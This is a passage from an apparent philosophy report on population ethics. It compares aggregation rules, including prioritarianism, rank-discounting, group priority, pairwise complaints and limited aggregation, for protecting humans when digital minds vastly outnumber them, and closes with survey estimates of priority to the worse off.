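1. Raise the humans one at a time from 10 to 50, taking one unit from every digital mind each time. Minimal non-aggregation approves each step. The humans end at 50 and the digital minds at 149.
2. Take one unit from the first human and give 50 units to each of a thousand digital minds. Do this 41 times, with a different thousand minds each time. Quantitative aggregation approves each trade. The human falls to 9, and 41,000 digital minds rise to 199.
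3. Repeat the second step for each of the other humans, always with new digital minds.

All the humans are now at 9 and all the digital minds at 199. Everyone is worse off than at the start, although no step was a change for the worse.

Requiring more gainers only increases the population needed to produce the contradiction. If a billion digital minds must gain before their benefits can outweigh one human's loss of one unit, a population of about 2.1 trillion digital minds is enough.

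One could object to the 41 trades that take a single human from 50 to 9. Sakamoto acknowledges that repeated small sacrifices can add up to a severe one for the same person, and thinks aggregation principles should apply only within a limited range of welfare levels. But this restriction does not significantly change the results.

The conflict can disappear if a fixed proportion of the population must gain, instead of a fixed number. Sakamoto calls this ratio aggregation. If half the population in the example must gain in every trade, each trade benefits more than a million digital minds. Each digital mind loses 51 units in the first step, but it then benefits from about a thousand of the 2,091 trades and gains more than 50,000 units on average. The digital minds end up far better off, so there is no conflict with Pareto. Sakamoto constructs a rule that satisfies ratio aggregation, minimal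 non-aggregation, Anonymity, Strong Pareto and Pigou-Dalton, assuming that the large gains are the same size in both demands and that the small losses are too.

That rule must violate replication invariance. Sakamoto proves that ratio aggregation and minimal non-aggregation conflict again if we require replication invariance along with Pigou-Dalton and Pareto. For some sizes of gain and loss, they conflict even without Pigou-Dalton.

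Counting proportions also makes a moral verdict depend on minds that neither gain nor lose. If half the population must gain to outweigh one human's small loss, large gains to 5 trillion of 8 trillion digital minds would be enough. If another 8 trillion existed and gained nothing, the same benefits to the same minds might no longer be enough. This is a strange way to protect humans from a population that can copy itself quickly, because adding more digital minds would weaken the claims of those already there.

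### The ways out and what they cost

The next table shows which principle each of several rules violates. Two of the rules have not come up earlier in this report. The geometric Gini doubles the weight on welfare with each step down the ranking from best off to worst off, and the pairwise complaint model favours whoever has the most at stake when we compare two outcomes.

| Rule | Minimal non-aggregation | Minimal aggregation | Replication invariance | No cycles |
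|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary prioritarianism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Total poverty shortfall | Yes | Only below the line | Yes | Yes |
| Geometric Gini | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pairwise complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If we allow cycles, then whichever outcome we choose, another may be better. Fleurbaey and colleagues regard the ban on cycles as a basic requirement and do not consider dropping it a promising solution.

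Without replication invariance, the degree of priority for the worse off can grow with the population. Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling too, but they see some sense in the alternative, because inequality might be more alarming in a larger population, where more people suffer from being disadvantaged. However, two worlds with the same proportions of humans and digital minds, at the same welfare levels, could then get opposite verdicts because one is larger.

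Minimising total poverty shortfall is the solution that keeps both of those principles. We fix a poverty line z and give each person below it a shortfall of g(z) − g(w), where w is their wellbeing and g is a concave priority function. Anyone at or above the line has a shortfall of zero. The outcome with the smaller total shortfall is better, and if the totals are equal, the one with the higher prioritarian sum is better. If g is the square root and the line is at 4, a person at 1 has a shortfall of √4 − √1 = 1. The rule is very close to Brown's version of the threshold rule, and its tiebreaker preserves Strong Pareto in the same way.

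In the example with five people, a line at 10 makes X better than Y because the first person's fall from 3 to 0 increases the total shortfall and the other four people's gains don't reduce it. The rule does add up benefits among people below the line. If one person falls from 3 to 2.9 while four others rise from 5 to 9, the total shortfall goes down. Fleurbaey and colleagues compare this to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off group rather than the worst-off individual.

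They acknowledge that, as with any absolute line, a tiny gain for someone just below it can justify bringing everyone else down to it. The line also doesn't protect humans below it from being outweighed by large numbers of digital minds that are below it too.

If we care only about which options are permissible, we could also apply minimal non-aggregation only when there are exactly two options. Suppose the only options are <1, 0, 4> and <1, 2, 3>. We might forbid the first because it takes 2 units from the second person to give the third person 1. If <0, 0, 9> is also available, we might permit <1, 0, 4>, because it already leaves the third person 5 units short of the 9 they could have had. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that some consistent theories of this kind satisfy the permissibility versions of the other conditions.

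Such theories violate a principle called Alpha, which requires that a permissible option remain permissible when we remove some of the other options. If we add Alpha, the impossibility returns. Fleurbaey and his two co-authors are split, with two accepting Alpha and the third rejecting it. The paper points out that some familiar theories also violate Alpha. For example, if a theory permits any option that is no worse than average, removing several bad options can raise the average and make a previously permissible option impermissible. Without Alpha, though, whoever draws up the list of policies could add an option that nobody intends to choose and thereby influence how well humans are protected.

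### The case for accepting aggregation

The remaining option is to give up minimal non-aggregation and keep ordinary prioritarianism. This preserves all of prioritarianism's axioms, along with replication invariance and minimal aggregation, but it allows swamping. Fleurbaey and colleagues assume that some non-aggregative priority is plausible and examine which theories are consistent with it. They do not argue against people who accept swamping.

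The chain of 500 people is an argument for aggregation. Moving from Z0 to Z100 takes 40,000 units of welfare from 400 people to give 100 others a total of 300. If that is a change for the worse, at least one of the steps must be too, even though each looks acceptable on its own. Treating a loss of one unit as too small to count is reasonable in a single decision, but a moral rule also has to cover a long series of decisions. A prioritarian can explain that each step makes things worse because 400 small losses add up to more than one gain of 3, even after we give the gain its extra weight.

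The case for minimal non-aggregation also depends on our reactions to numbers that we can't picture. We can understand what it means for a human to fall from 50 to 10, but 8 trillion separate gains feel much like 8 million. If we don't respond to the difference, our reluctance to let the gains add up may be weak evidence that they shouldn't.

A prioritarian can also protect humans very well without protecting them at every population size. At γ = 6, the break-even ratio is about 2 million digital minds per human. The highest of Shiller's main projections for 2050 is about 35 per human, which is below even a utilitarian's break-even ratio. Someone could choose γ by considering ordinary conflicts between people and accept whatever it implies for populations that may never exist.

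But digital minds make those populations less hypothetical. When Scanlon imagined a hundred million football fans, prioritarians could say that a conflict with trillions of beneficiaries would never arise. They can't be as confident of this if software can create another trillion beneficiaries in a few years. The people harmed by swamping may also lose most of what they have. A human whose welfare falls from 50 to 10 so that others can rise from 100 to 101 might accept that the gains add up and still object that nobody who gains has nearly as much at stake.

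That complaint has force, but by the theorem, we can uphold it at every population size, while keeping replication invariance and a ranking without cycles, only if we refuse to let large gains to the best off outweigh even the smallest loss to the worst off. Ordinary prioritarians find that refusal harder to defend than a very high but finite break-even ratio. Their position is strongest when each gain is substantial and weakest in cases like the standard one.

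## Rules that limit the force of numbers by changing how benefits are added

Ordinary prioritarianism adds up every weighted gain, so large numbers can outweigh the priority it gives to the worse off. Other rules keep some concern for the worse off but weight people by their rank from worst off to best off, apply priority to groups instead of individuals, or compare people one at a time without adding up benefits.

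### Weights that depend on rank

The geometric Gini rule gives the best-off person a weight of 1 and doubles the weight with each step down to the worst off. Its score for <2, 4, 6> is 4 × 2 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 6 = 22. Fleurbaey and colleagues point out that the worst-off person always has more weight than everyone else combined. With three people, the weights are 4 for the worst off and 3 for the others combined. With ten, they are 512 and 511. So a gain of one unit for the worst off outweighs a loss of one unit for everybody else, however many there are.

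Doubling at every step is extreme, since the forty-first person from the bottom then counts about a trillionth as much as the person at the bottom. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, propose a more flexible version. They rank people from the bottom up and give the person at rank r a weight of β^r, where β is a number between 0 and 1. For a population of fixed size, the score is

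β × u(w₁) + β² × u(w₂) + … + β^n × u(w_n)

Here w₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, w₂ is that of the second worst off, and u is an increasing function that need not be concave. If u is a straight line and β is one half, the ranking is the same as under geometric Gini.

Asheim and Zuber had future generations in mind. Suppose everyone, now and later, is equally well off, and the present generation could make a sacrifice that would benefit every later generation by the same amount. Utilitarianism requires the sacrifice if there are enough later generations, and leximin always forbids it. Under rank discounting, whether the sacrifice is required depends on the sizes of the sacrifice and the benefit.

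The standard case has the same structure. The N humans hold the lowest N ranks both with and without the policy, and the digital minds hold the ranks above. The weights form a geometric series, so the humans' combined weight is β(1 − β^N)/(1 − β), and the combined weight of any number of digital minds is less than β^(N+1)/(1 − β). Relative to the humans, the digital minds therefore always weigh less than

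β^N / (1 − β^N)

If u is linear, humans are safe from any number of digital minds when L/ε, the human loss divided by the digital gain, is at least this figure. In the standard case L/ε is 40, so humans are safe if β^N is at most 40/41.

| Number of humans | Smallest fall in weight from one rank to the next that protects them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 part in 41 |
| 1,000 | 1 part in 40,500 |
| 1 million | 1 part in 40.5 million |
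| 8 billion | 1 part in 324 billion |

These weights fall so slowly with rank that, among 8 billion humans, the best-off human would still count 97.6 per cent as much as the worst-off one. Yet no number of digital minds could justify the policy, because the weights keep falling through trillions of further ranks until additional minds add almost nothing.

This works only if the weights fall geometrically. The ordinary Gini rule gives the best off a weight of 1, the next best off 3, then 5, 7 and so on. Under that rule, 81 digital minds per human are enough to make the policy an improvement, about twice the utilitarian figure.

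Rank weights limit the effect of how many minds gain, but not of how much each one gains. If β is just low enough to protect 8 billion humans when each of the 8 trillion digital minds gains 1 unit, the policy would count as an improvement if each gained 1.1 units. A concave u makes the protection less fragile, because the break-even ratio R from ordinary prioritarianism then replaces L/ε. With γ = 2, R is 808 instead of 40, so at the same β the gains could be much larger before the policy counted as an improvement.

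If the digital minds are the worse-off group, rank weights work against humans far more strongly than ordinary prioritarianism does, because humans then hold the top ranks, where the weights are almost zero. Suppose humans fall from 50 to 10 and the 8 trillion digital minds start at 5. With the same nearly flat weights, a gain of a fifty-billionth of a unit for each digital mind would be enough to outweigh the human losses. Those gains total about 150 units of welfare, while the human losses total 320 billion.

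### Why bystanders and population size matter

Rank-discounted rules escape the impossibility theorems by violating replication invariance. Fleurbaey and colleagues illustrate this with geometric Gini:

| Distribution | Score | Distribution doubled | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| <5, 5> | 15 | <5, 5, 5, 5> | 75 |
| <3, 10> | 16 | <3, 3, 10, 10> | 66 |

The unequal distribution is better with two people but worse with four. The verdict on the standard case can also change as the population grows. Suppose β is 0.999 and u is a straight line. With one human and a thousand digital minds, the digital minds' combined weight is 632 times the human's, so their one-unit gains outweigh the human's 40-unit loss. With a hundred humans and a hundred thousand digital minds, the digital minds' combined weight is only 9.5 times the humans', which is too little to outweigh the humans' losses, so the policy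 makes things worse. The verdict changes once there are 25 humans, even though individual welfare levels and each group's share of the population stay the same.

This makes β hard to choose. Asheim and Zuber show that their rule approaches utilitarianism as β approaches 1 and leximin as β approaches 0. They also show that, for any fixed β, the rule ranks two distributions as leximin does once both are copied enough times. A value of β that produces a mild preference for equality in a village can therefore give the worse off nearly absolute priority in a world of trillions.

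Sakamoto regards this as a major flaw. In one of his examples, weights fall by about 1 per cent per rank and u is the square root. It is then better for a million people to be at 100 than for one to be at 90, 999 at 100 and 999,000 at 300. One person's loss of 10 units outweighs a gain of 200 units for each of 999,000 others, because the lowest thousand ranks carry nearly all the weight. Sakamoto also proves that no rule of this form satisfies ratio aggregation, whatever proportion of the population has to gain.

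These rules also violate Separability. Geometric Gini ranks (3, 10) above (5, 5). But if a third person is at 4 in both outcomes, the ranking reverses, with scores of 30 for (3, 10, 4) and 31 for (5, 5, 4). A third person at 0 or at 100 would not reverse it. Asheim and Zuber's axioms require independence only from people at the very top or very bottom of both distributions.

Only bystanders who rank between those affected therefore matter. In the earlier case with one human, a thousand digital minds and β at 0.999, the policy is an improvement. But if there were also about 2,760 animals at welfare 60, all unaffected by the policy, the digital minds would move up 2,760 ranks, their weights would shrink, and the policy would make things worse. It is hard to see why the existence of these animals should decide whether a human may be harmed.

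Asheim and Zuber (2022) accept this consequence in *Rank-discounting as a resolution to a dilemma in population ethics*. They give conditions under which only rank-dependent rules resolve the conflict between aggregation and non-aggregation, and conclude that evaluating even a policy of limited scope requires information about people it does not affect.

### What happens when the unaffected population is very large

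In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that geometric rank discounting comes to agree with a version of leximin as the unaffected population grows relative to the affected one. The result requires that some unaffected people have welfare levels below, above and between those of the people affected.

In their example, a large number of unaffected people are at 100. Two more people can either both be at 99, or one can be at 98 and the other at 1,000. With β = 0.99, the first option is better once there are about 1,135 unaffected people. One unit for the person at 98 then outweighs 901 units for the other, because more than a thousand people rank between them.

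One could instead let the weights level off at some positive number. Tarsney and Thomas prove that rules of this kind come to agree with total utilitarianism, as long as nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off unaffected person. If the weight at rank k is 1 + 999 × 0.99^k, the person at the bottom counts 990 times as much as someone very high up. A thousand humans in the standard case would then be protected against up to about 4,000 digital minds per human. But if there were also a thousand unaffected animals at welfare 5, the animals would take the lowest ranks and nearly all the extra weight, and the break-even ratio would drop to about 40.

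The extra weight at all ranks combined is equivalent to fewer than 100,000 ordinary people, so it makes almost no difference among 8 billion humans, even without counting animals. In a large population, the rule therefore becomes too much like leximin if the weights shrink towards zero, and too much like utilitarianism if they level off. The nearly flat geometric weights in the first table avoid both results only because we chose them for a population of one particular size.

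Unaffected populations are probably very large. In an earlier version of their paper, Tarsney and Thomas (2022) estimate that at least 660 quadrillion mammals have lived since the dinosaurs went extinct. Even if each counts for less because of its smaller brain and shorter life, they are equivalent to about 23 trillion humans, nearly three times the number of digital minds in the standard case. Most of these animals probably had a lifetime welfare close to zero, which would place them below the humans. Weights that level off would then give the humans no meaningful protection.

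A defender of rank weights could ignore everyone in the past, and everyone else we can no longer affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead people with the same values to work against each other. In one of their examples, two average utilitarians act at different times, and each considers only the people who might live from then on. The earlier one chooses a worse life over a better one, because the better life would end too soon to influence the later one's decision. Both would have preferred the outcome with the better life. Leaving out the past would also not be enough, since most choices leave most of the distribution of welfare among the next century's wild animals unchanged.

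Sensitivity to bystanders also allows manipulation. Tarsney and Thomas imagine total utilitarians in one galaxy who want average utilitarians in another to act as they do. The total utilitarians create an astronomical number of tiny, short-lived animals with bland lives and send proof of it. The average utilitarians can then barely affect the average, so they act much as total utilitarians would. Tarsney and Thomas do not consider this a weighty objection, because nearly every agent is open to some kind of exploitation. The objection seems more serious when the population includes software. Someone could run cheap minds at welfare 60 to weaken the claims of well-off digital minds under geometric weights, or at welfare 5 to weaken the claims of humans under weights that level off.

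### Sakamoto's alternative

Sakamoto proposes a rule that drops rank weights but still violates replication invariance. It combines the total shortfall below a poverty line with average welfare:

score = −λ × (total shortfall below the line) + (1 − λ) × (average welfare)

λ is a number between 0 and 1 that can vary with the size of the population. Because the rule adds up shortfalls but averages welfare, digital minds above the line can raise the score only by as much as they raise the average. In the standard case that is less than one unit, no matter how many minds there are. With the line at 60 and only one human, a λ of 1/41 is enough to rule out the policy at any ratio. For 8 billion humans, a λ of about three trillionths is enough.

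If we keep λ at 1/41 to protect each individual human, harming humans as a group becomes almost impossible to justify. Lowering all 8 billion from 50 to 49 would be acceptable only if each digital mind gained about 200 million units. Letting λ vary with population size doesn't help, because protecting one human against one-unit gains to everyone else requires a λ close to 1/41 or higher in any large population.

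The line also gives the worse off no extra weight when both groups are below 60. If the digital minds rise from 40 to 41, for example, both parts of the score weight everyone equally, and the break-even ratio is back to 40. Sakamoto suggests variants with several lines, or with a concave function below the line, which would raise that ratio.

Sakamoto is more troubled by cases in which the gains are large. He names one after Omelas, the fictional city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Suppose that λ is 0.2 and the line is at 0. Then it is better for one person to be at −100 and everyone else at 200 than for that person to be at 0 and everyone else at 100. To prevent this, he considers replacing average welfare with the average of a concave function that has an upper limit. Large gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing. He defends such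 a limit on the ground that human senses can register only so much, but a digital mind might not share that limitation.

### Giving priority to groups

Group prioritarianism, which the philosopher Frank Hong proposed in 2024, applies the concave function to the total welfare of each group. With humans and digital minds as the two groups, the score is

g(total human welfare) + g(total digital welfare)

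Hong reaches this view through an argument about replacement. Unlike the standard case, it concerns which minds to create. Suppose the resources for one happy human life could support ten digital minds, each with a hundred times that human's welfare. If the priority function is the square root, each digital mind contributes ten times as much as the human would have, and the ten together contribute a hundred times as much. So replacing the human is an improvement. If we repeat the step until no humans are left, transitivity implies that a world with only digital minds is better than any mixture. Capping the value of each life at the best human level would not help, because ten minds at the cap are still worth more than one human.

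Hong wants a case for keeping humanity that people who think only welfare matters could accept, but doesn't claim that they are right. Some intuitions about ordinary cases support giving weight to groups. If two equally well-off people are equally qualified for a job, and only one belongs to a historically marginalised group, it may seem better to hire that person. It may also seem wrong to destroy the habitat of 100 polar bears, each with 5 units of welfare, to build a mall that gives 1,000 people one unit each. Most people would explain these judgements by justice or biodiversity, but Hong explains them by the importance of a group's welfare.

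Hong considers how to divide resources between humans and digital minds, supposing that digital minds are a thousand times as efficient at turning resources into welfare. If g is the square root, humans should get about 0.1 per cent of the resources. If digital minds are ten thousand times as efficient, the human share falls to 0.01 per cent, the share that Shulman and Bostrom suggested might satisfy most human wishes. If g is the logarithm, humans get half, whatever the difference in efficiency. None of these shares depends on the number of digital minds.

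Using Atkinson functions on group totals gives the following results. The resource shares assume the thousandfold difference in efficiency.

| γ | Break-even ratio in the standard case, priority to individuals | Break-even ratio in the standard case, priority to groups | Human share of resources, priority to groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78 | 6,142 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 162 | No number is enough | 50% |
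| 2 | 808 | Larger numbers favour humans | 97% |

With γ = 1, raising every digital mind from 100 to 101 adds ln 1.01, or about 0.01, to the score, whether there are eight of them or 8 trillion. The humans' fall from 50 to 10 subtracts ln 5, or about 1.6.

The same feature gives small groups so much weight that a rule protecting humans from trillions of digital minds could sacrifice them to benefit a few. If there were only one digital mind, raising it from 100 to 501 would add slightly more than 1.6, which would justify taking all 8 billion humans from 50 to 10. With γ = 2, any number of digital minds below about 9.9 million could justify the policy in the standard case by gaining one unit each, although 8 trillion could not.

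Group priority can also work against the worst-off individuals. Suppose there are a million digital minds per human, and giving all resources to humans would bring every human to 100. With the logarithm, humans keep half and live at 50, while each digital mind lives at 0.05. Hong accepts that a small benefit to a better-off individual can matter more than a large benefit to a worse-off one if the better-off individual belongs to a much more disadvantaged group. In Hong's view, the alternative is to let digital minds that are slightly worse off than the average human crowd out human needs.

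### Who counts as a group?

Group prioritarianism is the same as ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and the same as utilitarianism if everyone belongs to one group. With the logarithm, each group gets an equal share of resources, so dividing the digital minds into nine groups would reduce the human share from a half to a tenth. Swamping therefore returns, but it now depends on the number of groups. In the standard case, 162 groups of digital minds would be enough to outweigh the humans, however few minds each group contained.

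Hong suggests that a grouping is morally relevant if it helps explain vast differences in welfare, as race and gender do in some societies. The distinction between humans and highly efficient digital minds would qualify, but grouping people by whether their surnames begin with K would not. Hong offers no full theory of groups, and argues that we cannot develop one without consulting our judgements about distribution. Hong compares this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. Lewis's theory relies on similarity between possible worlds, and we learn which similarities matter partly by considering which counterfactuals are true.

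This is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but if we count humans as a relevant group because we think they should keep a large share, we can't then use the formula to justify that share. Digital minds might also differ from one another far more than humans do. If minds with some architectures had a thousand times the welfare of minds with others, Hong's criterion would seem to put them in different groups.

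Taking the square root also means that splitting a group raises the total score even if welfare stays the same. One group with 1,000 units of welfare scores about 32, but two groups with 500 each score about 45 in total. We could apparently improve the world by dividing a population in two and mildly oppressing one half. Hong blocks this by making populations with different groups incomparable, so that creating a new group never makes the world better. The drawback is that creating one through oppression doesn't make the world worse either. Hong also considers replacing each human with ten digital minds that form a new group. The principle implies only that this would not be an improvement, and Hong replies that it would be impractical because we would have to treat every new group completely differently.

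A group's total also includes the welfare of past members. Suppose we can give one chocolate bar to either an Egyptian or an equally well-off non-Egyptian. If ancient Egypt had a golden age, group prioritarianism may favour giving it to the non-Egyptian. This resembles Parfit's complaint that under average utilitarianism, whether to have children depends on research in Egyptology. Hong replies that in group prioritarianism the past only affects who should benefit, and never makes it bad for a group to continue. Hong also considers sensitivity to history an advantage, since reparations are meant to make up for past injustice even after the groups have become equally well off.

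But a long history puts living humans at a disadvantage. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at about 100 billion. With g as the logarithm, if past humans added a trillion units to the human total, the loss in the standard case would subtract 0.26 from the score instead of 1.6. The smaller subtraction is still enough to reject the policy, but a newly created group of digital minds would have no past members to weaken its claims.

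Hong finds another case more worrying. A few royals are extremely well off, and a vast population has lives barely worth living. We can either double the welfare of everyone in the vast population or create one more royal with a life that is just okay. If g is concave enough, creating the royal is better. With γ = 2, this happens if the existing royals have 5,000 units in total, a million poor people have one unit each, and the new royal would have 50. The logarithm avoids this result because doubling a group's welfare always adds ln 2. But it still implies that doubling the welfare of five royals is better than raising a trillion poor people's welfare by 99 per cent.

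Hong considers two replies. We could calculate each group's welfare in a way that gives less weight to numbers, so that a huge population of very poor lives no longer counts as the better-off group. Or we could accept the result, since insects greatly outnumber humans and a view that always favoured the larger group might require us to give insects everything. A view that always favoured the group with the highest average would instead give everything to digital minds. Hong sees group prioritarianism as a reasonable middle ground between these two views. That may be so, but this defence also suggests that the appeal of group prioritarianism depends on humans' position relative to insects and digital minds.

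### Comparing complaints one at a time

Nagel and Scanlon suggest a more direct way to stop small gains from adding up. We compare what each individual stands to lose under each option, and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest. In the version Fleurbaey and colleagues analyse, a person's complaint against an option is how much lower g(w) is for them under that option than under the other. If the largest complaints are equal, we compare the second largest, and so on.

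They use the square root as g and compare <1, 25> with <4, 9>. The first person's complaint against <1, 25> is √4 − √1 = 1, and the second person's complaint against <4, 9> is √25 − √9 = 2. So <1, 25> is better, although it favours the better-off person. Between <4, 100> and <16, 81>, the worse-off person has the stronger complaint, by 2 to 1, so <16, 81> is better. Unlike leximin, the rule gives the worse off priority only when they have enough at stake.

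In the standard case, each human's complaint against the policy is √50 − √10, or about 3.9. Each digital mind's complaint against rejecting it is √101 − √100, or about 0.05. The policy is therefore worse at any ratio of digital minds to humans. It would still be worse if only one human lost. It would also be worse if one digital mind rose from welfare 1 to 1.1, although leximin would then favour the policy.

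Priority to the worse off contributes little to this result. The rule rejects the policy whenever R is above 1, meaning that one human's weighted loss is greater than one digital mind's weighted gain. R is 40 with no priority at all, and 2.4 if the digital minds rise from 5 to 6 and γ is 2. The rule can therefore protect humans even when they are the better-off group.

But the rule also ignores the number of humans. Suppose a single digital mind would rise from 100 to 194. With the square root, its complaint is slightly stronger than that of any human who would fall from 50 to 10, so the rule would let all 8 billion humans fall for the sake of that one mind. This couldn't happen with γ = 2, because no gain to a digital mind at 100 could match one human's loss. But the rule offers no protection against a utility monster if the priority function has no upper limit.

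Fleurbaey and colleagues' main objection is that the rule can go round in a circle. With the square root, the three outcomes in their example compare as follows:

| Comparison | Largest complaint against the first | Largest complaint against the second | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| <1, 1, 15> or <1, 0, 17> | 0.25 | 1 | <1, 1, 15> |
| <1, 0, 17> or <0, 0, 25> | 0.88 | 1 | <1, 0, 17> |
| <0, 0, 25> or <1, 1, 15> | 1 | 1.13 | <0, 0, 25> |

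The third person's losses are small enough to ignore in each of the first two comparisons, but together they are larger than either of the other people's gains. With digital minds, a series of ordinary decisions could have the same effect. Suppose we measure complaints in units of welfare and can repeatedly take one unit from every digital mind to raise a different human from 10 to 50. Under the rule, each step is an improvement, because the human gains 40 units and each digital mind loses only 1. After 41 steps, each digital mind has lost 41 units and no human has gained more than 40, so by the same rule we should have stayed where we began.

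A global version of the rule avoids the circle by measuring each person's complaint from the best they could get in any available option. With all three outcomes available, the largest complaint against <1, 1, 15> is 1.13, and the largest against each of the others is 1. Of those two, <1, 0, 17> has the smaller second-largest complaint, so under this rule we should choose it. Some option always has the weakest complaints, so there is always a permissible choice.

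Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the global version no longer guarantees priority to the worst off. In a larger example, a rich person could have anything from 15.5 to 25 units, depending on how many of 20 poor people we raise from 0 to 1. Under this rule, we stop when two poor people are still at 0 and the rich person is at 16. Helping those two would take only another half a unit from the rich person, but the rule measures the rich person's complaint from 25, the most they could have had.

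This could also remove the humans' protection in the standard case. Suppose we add a third option, which nobody intends to choose, with humans at 0 and digital minds at 200. Each digital mind can now complain about falling short of 200. With the square root, the strongest complaint against leaving things as they are rises to 4.14, the strongest against the original policy is 4.09, and the humans' complaint against the new option is 7.07. The original policy, which takes humans from 50 to 10, is therefore now the right choice, although it was the wrong one when there were only two options.

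### Adding up only the claims that are strong enough

Under limited aggregation, which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends, we add up claims but ignore any that are too weak compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The idea is that someone who would lose very little cannot reasonably ask another person to bear a far greater loss instead, even if many others would also lose very little.

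Suppose claims are measured in plain units of welfare, and a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. In the standard case, a digital mind's claim to one unit is irrelevant beside a human's claim to 40, so no number of digital minds can justify the policy. Limited aggregation also protects humans from a single digital mind that would gain 41 units, because the humans' claims are relevant to that mind's claim and total 320 billion units.

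The protection ends abruptly when the gains reach the cut-off. No number of digital minds could outweigh the humans if each would gain 3.9 units, but just over ten per human would be enough if each would gain 4. Letting the weight of a claim fade gradually to zero as it gets weaker relative to the strongest competing claim would remove this jump, but enough digital minds could still outweigh the humans if each would gain more than the cut-off.

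Sakamoto lists Voorhoeve's proposal among those that respect non-aggregation by giving up transitivity. To see how a circle arises, suppose that we can prevent only one of three harms:

- A: one human loses 40 units.
- B: 20 digital minds lose 5 units each.
- C: 1,000 digital minds lose 1 unit each.

Between A and B, the smaller claims are relevant, and we should prevent B because 100 units are more than 40. Between B and C, the smaller claims are relevant, and we should prevent C because 1,000 units are more than 100. But between A and C, the smaller claims are irrelevant, so we should prevent A. Fading weights would not remove this cycle, because larger groups in B and C would bring it back.

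A defender could reply that the rule is meant to guide choices, not to rank outcomes, and that we should test each claim against the strongest competing claim among all the options. When all three options are available, this makes the claims in C irrelevant, and we should prevent B. But this version of the rule violates Alpha, because if A stops being a threat, we should prevent C instead of B, even though nothing about B or C has changed.

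The same dependence on context appears when we add equal claims to both sides. Suppose that we can either save one human from losing 5 units or save 20 digital minds from losing 1 unit each. The digital minds' claims are relevant and total 20 units against the human's 5, so we should help the digital minds. Now suppose that whichever side we help, we also save another individual on that side from losing 40 units. The two new claims are equally strong, but they don't cancel out. The one-unit claims are now too weak to count against a claim of 40, while the human's claim to 5 units still counts, so we should help the human's side.

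Someone who accepts limited aggregation could reply that relevance should work this way, because a loss of one unit is trivial when someone else stands to lose 40. That is plausible when we are deciding whether the small claims can outweigh the large one, but less plausible here, because one person will lose 40 units whatever we do and we are only choosing between preventing a loss of 5 units and preventing 20 losses of one unit each.

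## What surveys show about people's priority to the worse off

In the standard case, protecting humans requires a γ of about 2.1 when there are a thousand digital minds per human and about 5.7 when there are a million. Someone who picks one of these values only because it protects humans can offer little reason for it to someone who prefers a lower one. The value would be easier to defend if people already gave that much priority to the worse off in ordinary choices between humans. Researchers' estimates of how much priority people give range from about 0.5 to about 11, largely because the researchers asked about different things in different ways.

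### How an answer becomes a value of γ

One common method uses a leaky bucket. Suppose we can take a small amount of welfare from someone at 100 and give it to someone at 50, but some of it will be lost on the way. If you think the transfer is worth making as long as at least a quarter arrives, then for you a unit at 50 counts four times as much as a unit at 100. Under Atkinson weights it counts 2^γ times as much, so your γ is 2. In general, if f is the smallest fraction that has to arrive, and the two people are at a lower level a and a higher level b, then

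γ = ln(1/f) / ln(b/a)

Someone with a γ of 2.12 would accept losing up to 77 per cent of a transfer from a person at 100 to a person at 50, and someone with a γ of 5.66 would accept losing up to 98 per cent.

The formula works only for small transfers. For larger changes, researchers find two outcomes that a person considers equally good and solve for the γ that gives both the same score.

### Why studies of income don't measure g

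Most of this research is about money. Layard and Oparina (2026) report in *What is the public's social welfare function?* that questions about transfers from richer to poorer people usually give a parameter between 0.1 and 0.5. When researchers ask people to choose between a richer but less equal society and a poorer but more equal one, the parameter ranges from 1 to more than 3.

Neither range is an estimate of γ, because a pound does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Even a utilitarian would therefore tolerate some leakage in a transfer of money. Suppose that welfare is proportional to y^(1−η), where y is income and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the usefulness of money falls. If we then apply an Atkinson function to welfare, the weight of an extra pound is proportional to y^(−e), where

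e = η + γ(1 − η)

Surveys about income measure e. If welfare is proportional to the square root of income, η is 0.5. An e of 3 then means a γ of 5, an e of 1 means a γ of 1, and an e of 0.5 means a γ of 0, which is no priority to the worse off. The lower estimates from transfer questions would imply a slight priority for the better off. If welfare instead rises with the logarithm of income, a utilitarian already has an e of 1. So we can't get γ from these studies without settling how much money adds to welfare at each level of income, and small disagreements about that change the result a lot.

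The same applies to *Who Should Get Money?* (Capozza and Srinivasan, 2023), which used an experiment with real stakes to estimate how much weight Americans give to an extra dollar of consumption for different people. Those weights combine priority to the worse off with the fact that an extra dollar is less useful to people who have more, and with other ideals such as equality of opportunity, though they may be just what a tax authority needs.

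### Priority over life satisfaction

Layard and Oparina avoid the problem by asking about life satisfaction, which people rate from 0 to 10. In August 2025 the polling company YouGov put their questions to 2,068 adults, chosen to represent the UK population. Respondents first rated their own lives. They then learned that raising someone from 2 to 3 was worth 100 units of importance, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to say how important it was to raise someone by one point from each higher level. The median answers were:

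| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

These answers give a γ of 0.48, which makes the priority function close to a square root. With this γ, 76 digital minds per human would be enough to outweigh the human losses in the standard case. The median respondent chose 49 for the last step, whereas a γ of 2.12 would have required an answer of about 4.

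The true figure may be somewhat higher, because many respondents struggled with the task. The 21 per cent who reported that the questions made no sense to them tended to give every step the same importance, and their estimated γ was slightly below zero. Among those who found the questions completely clear, γ was 0.61. But none of the groups that Layard and Oparina compare, by comprehension, age, income, marital status and so on, had a γ above 0.68, and even that value would protect humans only up to about 100 digital minds per human.

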